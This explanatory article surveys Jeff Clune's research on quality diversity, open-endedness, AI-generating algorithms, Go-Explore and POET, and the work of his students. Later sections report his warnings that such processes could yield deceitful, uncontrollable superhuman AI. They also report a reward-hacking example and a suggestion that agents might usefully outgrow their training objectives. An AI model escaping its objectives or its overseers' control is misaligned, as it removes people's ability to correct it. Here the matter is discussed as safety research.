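# Jeff Clune's influence on AI research through his students, the open-endedness community and the idea of AI-generating algorithms

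## What are quality diversity, open-endedness and AI-generating algorithms?

Jeff Clune is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia. Much of his research starts from the puzzle in evolutionary biology of how a process as simple as random variation and selection could produce things as varied and capable as living creatures, and whether a computer program could do something similar. This work centres on three ideas. Quality diversity is a family of search methods that look for many different solutions, each good of its kind, instead of one best solution. An open-ended algorithm is meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed final goal. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, is Clune's name for an algorithm that itself learns how to produce general AI, by which he means AI roughly as smart as people or smarter. According to the account Clune gave Gormely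 (2022) in *New Vector Faculty Member Jeff Clune's quest to create open-ended AI systems*, quality diversity is a step towards open-ended systems, which are a step towards AI-GAs.

According to his published CV, Clune has worked at both universities and companies. He finished his doctorate at Michigan State University in 2010, then spent three years at Cornell University, where the roboticist Hod Lipson advised him. In 2013 he became a professor at the University of Wyoming. From 2017 to 2019 he was also a founding member and senior research manager of Uber AI Labs, which grew out of a start-up Uber had bought. He led a research team at OpenAI from 2020 to 2022, joined the University of British Columbia in 2021, advised DeepMind from 2023 to 2025, and co-founded the company Recursive in January 2026.

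### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

A search algorithm looks for good solutions in a space too large to check one by one, such as all the ways a six-legged robot could move its legs. A simple method is to take the best solution so far, change it a little at random, and keep the change if it scores better. This fails on what researchers call deceptive problems, where reaching a much better solution requires going through worse ones first. Because the method rejects worse solutions, it gets stuck on one that is better only than those similar to it.

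Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who later worked with Clune at Uber, had proposed a remedy called novelty search, which ignores the score and rewards only behaviour unlike anything seen before. In 2011 they introduced novelty search with local competition, which brings competition back, but only between similar solutions. They pointed out that racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers is a poor way to find the fastest butterfly. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) counts this method as the first quality-diversity algorithm.

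MAP-Elites came next, and its main attraction is that it is so much simpler. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, ask the user for a way to score solutions and for a few traits in which the solutions should differ. Dividing each trait into steps gives a grid of cells. The program fills some cells with random solutions and then repeats one short routine:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy the solution in it.
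2. Change the copy at random.
3. Run the changed copy, and record its score and its traits.
4. Find the cell that matches those traits. If the cell is empty, or the newcomer scores higher than the occupant, the newcomer takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.

The grid is the archive, the store of earlier solutions from which the search picks its starting points. Nobody knows in advance which change to a robot's controller will produce which traits, so the program cannot target a particular cell. It has to run each candidate to find out which cell it belongs in.

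In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used a grid of this kind for a real six-legged robot. They scored each gait by its walking speed and described it by six traits, the share of time that each leg spent on the ground. Each trait could take five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), so the grid had 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. The search in simulation filled about 13,000 of them with a gait.

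Six dimensions are hard to picture, so suppose there are only two traits, the share of time the front legs touch the ground and the share of time the rear legs do. The numbers are invented. The archive starts with two gaits, one in the cell (0.5, 0.5) that moves at 0.20 metres per second and one in the cell (0.75, 0.25) that moves at 0.09 metres per second.

| Round | Parent's cell and speed | New gait's cell and speed | Occupant of that cell | Result |
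| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5), 0.20 | (0.75, 0.5), 0.05 | none | kept |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5), 0.20 | (0.5, 0.5), 0.18 | 0.20 | discarded |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.5), 0.05 | (0.75, 0.25), 0.14 | 0.09 | takes the cell |
| 4 | (0.75, 0.25), 0.14 | (0.5, 0.5), 0.26 | 0.20 | takes the cell |

The gait from round 1 has a quarter of its parent's speed, so a search for speed alone would have discarded it at once. It survives here because nothing else in the archive walks that way, and in round 4 one of its descendants is faster than anything in the original archive. Clune calls this goal switching, where a solution that the search was improving for one cell turns out, after a change, to be the best yet for another.

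Experiments suggest that this also happens outside an invented table. Mouret and Clune trained small neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina", then traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen solutions. The lineages passed through many distant regions of the grid, though four is a small sample. A separate experiment they cite gives stronger evidence: MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than a search devoted to each cell alone. In the retina task, it also beat three rival methods over 20 runs each, even at finding the single best network, which was the sole aim of one of those methods. However, Mouret and Clune labelled all their results preliminary and said they would redo the experiments. They had released the draft early because other researchers were already using the algorithm and wanted something to cite.

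The robot experiment is firmer evidence that a stock of varied solutions is useful. When the robot lost a leg, its speed with the standard hand-designed gait dropped from 0.24 to 0.04 metres per second. Cully and colleagues had the robot try promising gaits from the archive and, after each trial, revise its estimates for similar gaits. It reached a median of 0.21 metres per second on five legs. Across four kinds of damage, the process took about a minute and eight trials. The same trial-and-error method without the archive, working directly on the 36 numbers that define a gait, found no working controller, so the recovery depended mainly on the archive.

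It also found behaviors its designers had ruled out. One cell was for walking with no foot ever touching the ground. In his MIT talk *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms*, Clune (2023) recalled that the team thought the speed recorded there was a bug until they looked and saw that the simulated robot was moving.

Still, a grid of 15,625 cells is finite. Once the search has filled every cell it can reach, it can only improve the solutions in those cells, and the robot and the floor it walks on never change.

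### Open-endedness

*Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes life on Earth as a single run of one algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. The evolutionary algorithms that people write tend to settle on an answer or get stuck after a couple of days. An open-ended algorithm would keep producing new things for longer, and it need not copy biology. Human culture and technology also seem to keep producing new problems along with new solutions.

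Open-endedness has proved hard to define precisely. In 1992 Mark Bedau, a researcher in artificial life, proposed a set of measurements for it, and a simulated world called Geb later passed the strictest of them. Yet such worlds were visibly nothing like nature. Stanley and colleagues suspect that judging open-endedness is partly subjective. Bicycle gears, for example, are an impressive invention only if there are hills and somebody wants to climb them.

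Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, all of them at Google DeepMind, made the observer part of the definition. A system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items, and E for the average over chance. Novelty means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

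$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that having seen more always helps:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps jumping to random, unrelated channels continues to surprise the viewer but fails the learnability condition, because the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses the same two conditions.

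The definition by Hughes and colleagues is broader than Clune's. Under it, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, is open-ended for a human observer, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could then learn from. Clune had written in 2019 that self-play produces nothing like an open-ended explosion, since no amount of playing Go will produce a program that drives or writes poetry. In the 2023 talk, he reserved the term for algorithms that "truly innovate forever" and said that nobody had yet built one. He estimated that the field had gone from algorithms worth running for a day to algorithms worth running for a few months.

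Open-endedness and AI-GAs are also distinct, and Clune gives an example of each without the other. Someone could give an AI-GA the goal of passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The AI-GA would stop once it met that goal by producing a general AI, so it would not be open-ended. And an open-ended algorithm could keep producing new kinds of music for ever without producing an intelligent machine. Clune still expects progress on either problem to help with the other.

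### The argument for AI-generating algorithms

Clune begins the 2019 paper by complaining that most AI papers introduce or improve a single component, such as a form of memory or a way to explore. He calls this the manual approach and says it commits the field to two phases. In Phase One, researchers find all the building blocks of intelligence, and in Phase Two they put them together. He lists nearly sixty candidate blocks, calls the list very partial, and asks how many more there are.

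He thinks Phase Two is the part people avoid discussing. Components interact, so one that works well with some parts may fail with others, and a machine made of dozens of opaque learned modules would be very hard to debug. The more ambitious systems at the time combined roughly six to thirteen components. Clune also doubted that academic habits suited Phase Two. Scientists are rewarded for working in small teams and publishing several papers a year, while Phase Two might need something like the Apollo programme.

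His alternative is to let an algorithm learn as much of the machine as possible. That takes what he calls the Three Pillars.

The first pillar is learned architectures. Researchers run a search over possible wirings of a neural network instead of designing the wiring by hand. This was the most developed pillar in 2019, when a network found by such a search held the record on ImageNet, a highly competitive test of image recognition.

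The second is learned learning algorithms, or meta-learning, in which an outer process improves the learner that an inner process then trains. In one version, the outer process searches for starting values from which a network can learn any of a range of tasks in a few steps. In another, it trains a network whose internal activity comes to work as a learning method. The outer process can be slow and inefficient as long as it produces a learner that is fast, much as evolution took a very long time to produce animals that learn within a lifetime.

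The third is automatically generated learning environments, which Clune considered the least studied and most difficult of the three. A learner needs the right challenges in the right order, and people cannot write them all. Simply rewarding gains in measured intelligence would not work either. In an example Clune took from Stanley and Lehman, breeding bacteria for their IQ scores would give no signal until the bacteria were about as clever as a child. He therefore favoured an open-ended process that keeps generating new challenges along with agents that solve them, and he offered POET, which he and colleagues at Uber had just built, as a first step. He did not know what such a process should reward. His best guess was to favour a new environment if agents trained elsewhere learn it faster than beginners do and still have something to learn there. The first condition keeps the challenges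 related to one another, and the second excludes trivial or impossible ones.

Two arguments support this approach. The first is that learned systems have replaced hand-designed ones before. In computer vision, researchers first wrote whole programs by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors by hand and let a program learn how to combine them, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything from data. The fully learned systems performed best, and Clune expects learned methods to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning itself. The second argument is that Darwinian evolution, an unintelligent process, produced the human mind, which shows that an algorithm can generate intelligence.

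The existence proof shows that such a process can succeed given a planet and a few billion years, but not whether a shortened version is practical. Clune acknowledged that an AI-GA might need orders of magnitude more computing power than existed, and that it was an open question whether that power would arrive before the manual approach succeeded. He also expected the manual approach to produce the better and more useful systems "in the near to middle term". He thought an AI-GA was more likely than not to reach general AI first, though with high uncertainty, and argued that even a 1% to 5% chance would justify much more investment than the idea was getting.

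The distinction between the two approaches is also not entirely clear. Clune wrote that if the manual approach succeeded with only a few simple components instead of hundreds, this would vindicate the AI-GA view, since the AI-GA approach is itself a search for a small set of simple building blocks. On that reading, it is hard to see how the manual approach could clearly win unless somebody succeeded by combining dozens of hand-made parts.

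At a conference debate in 2019, a fellow speaker asked how Clune would manage all this without a planet-sized computer. In the 2023 talk, Clune answered partly that researchers would find better abstractions, and that they needed to reproduce only the intelligence that evolution had produced, not the birds and platypuses. But he put most weight on human data. Language models such as GPT-4 had become capable by training on what people had written, and an open-ended system could start from the same kind of data. The 2019 paper had already suggested giving the environment generator access to the internet, but it mainly described an algorithm that works its way up from scratch. Starting from human data is a different approach, and it should take much less computation.

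### "Not an evolutionary approach"

Readers tended to call AI-GAs an evolutionary approach because so much of the case for them rests on evolution. Clune objected to the label for two reasons. First, the outer loop can use any method of improvement, including evolutionary algorithms and the gradient methods that train most neural networks. Second, as he openly acknowledged, many machine-learning researchers had decided that evolutionary methods were not worth their time, and he did not want them to dismiss AI-GAs by association. His objection is correct about the optimiser, but the inspiration is still evolutionary, since the same paper describes AI-GAs as modelled on what happened on Earth.

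### The paper's own warning

Clune himself raised the dangers of AI-GAs. He wrote that an AI-GA is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence superior to our own. He warned that progress might not be gradual, and that a researcher could add the last necessary ingredient without knowing it and discover the result the next morning. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs, but considered it much more conceivable with AI-GAs than with the manual approach.

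He also expected an AI-GA to give researchers less control over the values of the AI it produced, because they would set up a competition instead of designing each part. If an AI-GA imitated the harsher side of natural selection, it might produce violence, deceit and cunning because those traits helped agents survive in their simulated world. If the harsher version was faster, or people believed it was, some of them would have a reason to build it. Evolution also caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and Clune worried that a process modelled on it might do the same to artificial agents, if such agents can feel. He expected many readers to dismiss this concern.

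The paper is much better at identifying the safety problem than at solving it. It calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs, and for the people who build them to take part, but it proposes no method for controlling such a process. Control is difficult because the approach is attractive for its ability to produce surprises. Jane Wang, a DeepMind researcher who works on meta-learning, told Heaven (2021), in *Getting AI to create itself*, that open-endedness is unexpected by definition, which makes it harder to control.

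Clune published the idea despite the approach's greater danger because he believed that technology on balance does more good than harm, though he allowed that this one might be an exception. He also thought that society would pursue the fastest path to general AI whatever he did, and would prepare better if it knew about the path early. People he respected had argued with him at length against making the idea public, and he wrote that the decision had not been easy.

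## What did Clune's early students and colleagues carry into later AI research?

Jason Yosinski, Anh Nguyen, Joost Huizinga and Adrien Ecoffet all wrote influential papers with Clune. Only Nguyen and Huizinga did their doctorates under him, at the University of Wyoming, and his CV lists him as their sole adviser. Ecoffet worked on Clune's team at Uber AI Labs, where Clune and Kenneth Stanley managed him jointly. Huizinga also joined that team, and he and Ecoffet later moved to Clune's group at OpenAI.

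Yosinski was Clune's colleague rather than his student. He was at Cornell, and Clune does not list him among his advisees. The two began publishing together in 2011, when Clune was a postdoc under Hod Lipson and they were evolving gaits for a walking robot. Lipson is a co-author on most of their early papers.

### What each layer of a network learns

Networks trained on photographs nearly always learn to detect edges and blobs of colour in their first layer. The last layer has to be specific to its task, because each output stands for one category. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune, Yoshua Bengio and Lipson measured where features change from general to specific.

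They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images in each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. The network trained entirely on B got 62.5% of test images right. If the new network did as well, the copied layers were general. They repeated this test for each number of copied layers from one to seven. Each network took about nine and a half days to train.

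Cutting a network in two might itself lower accuracy, though, so they also copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B again. The copied features suited the task, but accuracy still fell, most of all when the cut came after layer 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and the upper layers could not recover that match alone. This control let them separate that effect from specialisation, which was the main cause of the drop in transfer only at layers 6 and 7. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly.

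Features transferred less well between dissimilar tasks. When the data was split into man-made and natural things, accuracy fell by 25% at the last layer tested, compared with 8% when it was split at random. Even so, transferred features worked better than random ones.

Most surprisingly, networks whose copied layers kept learning on the new task (fine-tuning) beat those trained only on B by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% with at least five copied layers. Longer training did not explain the gain, because the controls trained for just as long and did not improve. Until then, researchers had borrowed features mainly because they lacked data, but here the new task had hundreds of thousands of images.

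Other groups had already reused features successfully, so Yosinski and colleagues contributed the careful measurement. Later researchers used their method as a standard for comparison. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018), for example, checked a newer measure of generality against it, in networks that did not work with photographs. Fine-tuning a network that somebody else has trained is now routine, but the practice was spreading before 2014, so their paper deserves only part of the credit.

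### Pictures that mean nothing to people

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found the images that fooled networks in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) by accident, while trying to evolve pictures that a network would recognise and that they hoped people would recognise too.

They used MAP-Elites with an archive that had one place for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A picture's score in each category was the network's confidence that it belonged there. The program compared each changed picture with the current best in every category, so a descendant of the best "starfish" could become the best "baseball".

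The results depended on how the program stored a picture. In one version it stored every pixel separately, which produced something like television static. In the other it stored a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website Stanley had helped build, had already bred recognisable objects with such networks.

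On a simple network that reads handwritten digits, both versions needed fewer than 50 generations to produce meaningless images that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet network was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only about 22%, although 45 categories had a picture that scored 99% or more. With patterned pictures the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs. Most of these pictures were unrecognisable, but many contained a feature of their category, such as a baseball's red stitching. The network had learned the features that distinguish a baseball from the other 999 categories, so it could label a picture as a baseball without the rest of the ball being there.

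Adding the fooling pictures to the training data under their own label is an obvious remedy. This failed fifteen times in a row for the digit network, as each retrained network could be fooled by a new batch. It worked better on ImageNet, where median confidence dropped from 88% to 12%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the new category, so it had probably learned to recognise the style of the pictures more than what made them fooling.

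MAP-Elites was convenient here but not essential. Nguyen and colleagues got the same result by evolving pictures for one category at a time. Gradient methods, which adjust the pixels directly, also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. A study the year before had already found a gap between human and machine vision by showing that a change too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues added that a network could confidently label a picture that didn't resemble anything at all.

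The same technique can help show what a network has learned, by searching for the image that most strongly activates a particular neuron. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used it in a series of feature-visualisation papers with several other co-authors in 2015 and 2016, and reviewed the subject in 2019. Nguyen is now an associate professor at Auburn University, where he has tested vision-language models, which take in both images and text.

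Yosinski and Clune also worked with Li, Lipson and Hopcroft on *Convergent Learning* (2015), in which they investigated whether different networks learn the same representations. The question is attracting interest again, and the press coverage listed on Clune's CV includes a 2026 Quanta Magazine article headed "Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality". In a less optimistic 2025 paper, Clune, Kumar, Lehman and Stanley hypothesized that networks' internal representations are "fractured" and "entangled". Both ideas could be true, since different networks could all learn similarly entangled representations.

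### Go-Explore

Huizinga and Ecoffet's best-known work with Clune is about exploration. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which is difficult when rewards are rare. In the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to get past a long series of obstacles before scoring. In *Pitfall*, so many actions lose the player a few points that most programs learned to stand still.

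Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, explained why giving programs a bonus for reaching new places had often failed. Suppose a program starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, and then moves to the eastern one. By the time it has finished there, it has forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the western maze, and it no longer gets a bonus for walking back. Programs also usually mix random moves into everything they do, so they often fail to get back to a distant place.

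Go-Explore keeps a record of where it has been and does not experiment on the way back. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, which *Nature* published in 2021, describe the procedure:

1. Remember. Shrink each screen to a coarse grey image, treat screens that then look alike as one cell, and store each cell in an archive with the best route to it.
2. Return. Pick a cell, preferring promising ones, and go straight back to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
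3. Explore. Take 100 random actions from there, usually repeating the previous action so that the player keeps moving in one direction.
4. Update. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program has found a better route to an old cell, replace the old route.
5. Make the result robust. Once the search has found good routes, train a neural network to imitate them while random disturbances interfere with its play.

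Lehman and colleagues described Go-Explore as an enhanced version of MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites changes a controller and runs it again from the beginning, while Go-Explore continues from a point it has already reached.

Ecoffet and colleagues trained final networks for eleven games that were especially hard to explore or that earlier programs had not mastered. The networks beat the average human score on all eleven. For the other 44 games in the set, the team ran only the search, which also found routes with better-than-human scores. The table gives mean scores for the two hardest games.

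| Player | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from hand-chosen facts | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore without resets, hand-chosen facts | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The hand-chosen facts were the player's position and room and, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, also the level and the keys held. With these facts, Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million in that game. It was still the best program of its day without them, but on *Pitfall* it barely outscored the average person.

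### The objection about resetting the game

When the Uber team announced its first Go-Explore results in November 2018, critics complained that the program had an unfair advantage because the game behaved identically every time and the program could jump back to any saved moment. In The Register's *Montezuma's Revenge can finally be laid to rest* (2018), Julian Togelius, who researches AI for games, said that Go-Explore "throws the whole RL problem overboard and decides to simply search instead". He thought it might suit a warehouse whose layout never changes. Rupam Mahmood of the robotics start-up Kindred AI pointed out that the real world is less predictable and keeps changing while a program computes.

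Lehman and colleagues replied within days. They mainly argued that only the finished program has to cope with chance. Engineers train most robots in simulators, which they can save and reset, so there is little reason to give up that ability during training. They also admitted they had missed that, since 2017, some researchers had tested programs with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the last move whatever the player does. After they retrained their program for this, its average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was 281,264, down from the 469,209 they had announced but still far above the previous best of 11,347. They accepted that they had not tested it with chance also interfering during training, and suggested separate benchmarks for the two situations.

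Ecoffet and colleagues gave a fuller answer in the 2020 paper. They trained a network to return to a chosen cell, so the program no longer needed to reload anything. This version scored much lower than the one with resets, as the last row of the table shows, though it was still improving when the runs ended. It comfortably beat the earlier algorithms, but with the help of the hand-chosen facts. Another team had independently built a version that also returned without resets, but its results were weaker.

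Togelius was right that the original program was mostly search. The later experiments show that remembering and returning are useful even without resets, and that resets make them far more powerful. Ecoffet and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two behind latched doors, with no reward until it succeeded. The trained networks succeeded in 99% of trials, while a standard learning algorithm earned no reward in a billion frames.

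### From random moves to human knowledge

Go-Explore starts with random actions and no knowledge of how people play a game. At OpenAI, Huizinga, Ecoffet and Clune took the opposite approach with Baker and others in *Video PreTraining* (2022), which taught a program to play Minecraft from online videos that did not record which keys the players had pressed. According to MIT Technology Review's headline, the program learned from 70,000 hours of video. NeurIPS selected the paper for a talk, as it did with fewer than 2% of submissions. Huizinga and Ecoffet have stayed at OpenAI.

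At the University of British Columbia, Clune returned to Go-Explore with *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024). It uses GPT-4 to make the three decisions that the original program left to hand-written rules or chance: which stored state to return to, what to do there, and which discoveries to keep. Because nobody has to define in advance what counts as interesting, the program can keep discoveries that its designers did not foresee.

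They tested it on an arithmetic puzzle (reaching 24 from four numbers), a grid world task of placing one object next to another, and a text game about cooking. They also removed GPT-4's decisions one at a time. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Version | Puzzle | Grid world | Cooking game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 makes all three decisions | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Random choice of state | 96 | 48 | 76 |
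| Keeps every discovery | 93 | 64 | 64 |
| Random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the gain came from choosing sensible actions, the part of the system least derived from Go-Explore, but the archive also helped. In the cooking game, the full system beat the next-best GPT-4 agent, which had no archive, by 36 percentage points. In a maze game, it was the only method that found the coin.

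Lu and colleagues did not test their method against classic Go-Explore at its best. In the grid world each program had only 250 steps, while the original method was designed for millions or billions. They also used a simple general rule for choosing states because writing good rules for each text game would have taken too long, which is a fair point in favour of their own method. They kept the assumption that had annoyed the critics in 2018, that the program can restore any earlier state. They suggest that a language model could instead find its own way back if shown the earlier route.

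### Control and creativity

While still at Uber, Ecoffet and Clune had also worked on the safety problem that Clune raised in his paper on AI-generating algorithms. With Lehman, they asked in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) whether researchers can control an open-ended search without destroying the creativity that makes it worth running.

In ordinary machine learning, the designer turns a goal into a score and the program maximises the score. This goes wrong if the score is a poor match for the goal. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt for ever. In an open-ended search, the link between the goal and the reward is much looser. The designer may want a safe general intelligence, but the algorithm's rewards are only a guess about which pressures might eventually lead to one. The agents that emerge may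 then learn goals that match neither the designer's wishes nor the algorithm's rewards.

Ecoffet and colleagues use human evolution as an example. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want food and sex, and who use birth control. A designer who had wanted organisms devoted to reproducing would call this mismatch a failure, but Ecoffet and colleagues think it is the source of nearly everything of moral worth, because people could question their inherited drives and pursue justice, love or learning instead. While most safety research tries to tie an AI closely to a stated objective, they suggest that in open-ended search it may sometimes be desirable for agents to outgrow the objective they started with.

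This is the most original and least reassuring part of the paper. People approve of the values humans ended up with, but they judge them by those same values. Agents that outgrew their training could be just as pleased with their own values while their designers were horrified. The paper concedes that a very capable system could pursue a worthless goal.

They compare the choice to two societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they study and who they can tell, and progress nearly stops. Nobody knows what the best arrangement in between would be. To find out more, they suggest studying whether evolution tends to produce similar results when it runs again. The evidence from biology is mixed, but if it does, designers might be able to steer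 a search by setting its starting conditions.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* discussed the same tension in 2025 and added a practical difficulty. An open-ended system keeps changing, so constraints that keep it safe early on may stop working later. Somebody would have to keep revising them for as long as the system runs.

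## How did Clune help build the quality-diversity and open-endedness communities?

Clune came to both subjects after others had started them. A small group of researchers in artificial life, which builds simulated worlds to study evolution, had worked on open-ended evolution for many years. Lehman and Stanley broke with most machine-learning researchers, who assumed that a program should pursue a set goal. They first developed novelty search, which they used to solve deceptive mazes and get simulated robots to walk on two legs. They then developed the first quality-diversity algorithm.

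Another community studies curiosity and learners that set their own goals. Its *Intrinsically Motivated Open-ended Learning* (IMOL) workshops bring roboticists together with psychologists and philosophers. Clune has spoken at the workshops, but he did not found the community.

MAP-Elites gave the field a quality-diversity algorithm simple enough for other groups to adopt quickly. On his CV, Clune calls it the most popular algorithm of its kind. It reached a far larger audience through a six-legged robot that recovers from damage, which appeared on the cover of *Nature* in 2015.

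### Mouret, Cully and the damaged robot

Antoine Cully and Jean-Baptiste Mouret designed the robot study, and Cully and Danesh Tarapore ran the experiments. Cully and colleagues credit all four, including Clune, with discussing further experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper. Mouret and Cully's group in Paris was working on damaged robots before Clune joined them. A scholarship of Cully's helped fund *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), where Clune appears only in the acknowledgements, for helpful comments. So Clune shares the credit for the algorithm with Mouret, but Mouret and Cully deserve more of the credit for the robot study.

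The robot at first gives little weight to the speeds its archive predicts, because they come from a simulation of an undamaged robot. After an injury, it balances trying gaits with high predicted speeds against trying gaits whose predictions are more uncertain. It stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. Trials that are slower than predicted lower the predictions, and therefore this threshold.

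The team tested six conditions, with 40 runs for each. These are the median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

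The paper's claim of recovery in less than two minutes holds for a typical run, but about one run in twenty with serious damage took longer than 134 seconds. The method also worked on a robotic arm with eight joints, which learned to reach a bin despite 14 combinations of faults, usually within 30 seconds.

The robot did about as well when the team described gaits by six traits drawn at random from a list of 63. This result probably matters more for the spread of MAP-Elites, because users have to choose the traits themselves and it helps if a mediocre choice still works.

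*Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery* (2016) pointed out the main limitation, which was that every trial had to begin from the same starting state. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016), which Clune did not co-author, removed this restriction. The damaged robot recovered most of its ability to walk while moving to a series of targets, without being carried back between trials.

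### POET: obstacle courses and walkers

In all of this work the robot's surroundings stay fixed, which limits how much there is to discover. In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Stanley had tried changing the surroundings too, by evolving mazes alongside programs that solve them. A maze could reproduce if some program solved it, and a program could reproduce if it solved some maze. The mazes became more complicated, but the system deleted any maze that no program could solve immediately, even if a program could have learned to solve it with practice.

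Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, added the practice. Clune and Stanley were the joint senior authors. POET trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, and each course has its own walker with a small neural network as its controller. A handful of numbers describes a course: the roughness of the ground, the width of gaps, and the size of stumps and steps. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then does three things repeatedly:

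1. Create courses. When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET can make randomly altered copies of that course. It discards a copy if the walker's score on it is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
2. Train. Each walker practises on its own course.
3. Transfer. At intervals, POET tries every walker on all the other courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

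Transfer was essential. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along without fully standing up, which was good enough there. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. POET later moved that walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The original shuffler reached 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfer off, POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

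They also tried to solve POET's courses by ordinary training from scratch. On courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores from five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the 230 points needed to count as solved. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still loses far fewer points than falling. A curriculum that raised the difficulty step by step, using as much computation as POET, often solved the easier courses but not the harder ones.

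This comparison favours POET, because all the targets were courses that POET had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended algorithms are hard to test in any other way, and that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a problem chosen in advance. The experiment without transfer is better evidence, since both versions generated their own courses.

A POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and however long it lasted, it could only produce obstacle courses made of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up from largely the same team, lists this limited range of obstacles among the original's weaknesses, along with the lack of a general measure of open-ended progress.

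### OMNI: which tasks are worth learning?

A larger space of tasks creates a new problem, because most of what an agent could learn is pointless. A household robot could spend forever learning to arrange the silverware in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and suitably difficult, so a test like POET's would accept them all. Researchers had written many formulas for novelty or interest, but programs tend to get high scores from such formulas by producing things that differ only superficially.

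In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to judge interestingness, reasoning that a model trained on human writing has learned roughly what people find interesting. Jenny Zhang is a doctoral student of Clune's, and Stanley was also a co-author.

OMNI first identifies which tasks the agent can currently learn. It tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages of the agent's success on each task, one of which changes more slowly. If the averages differ, the agent is either improving or forgetting, and OMNI schedules more practice on that task. It then gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and uses the model to classify other tasks as interesting or boring. If a task is classified as boring, OMNI multiplies the task's chance of selection by 0.001.

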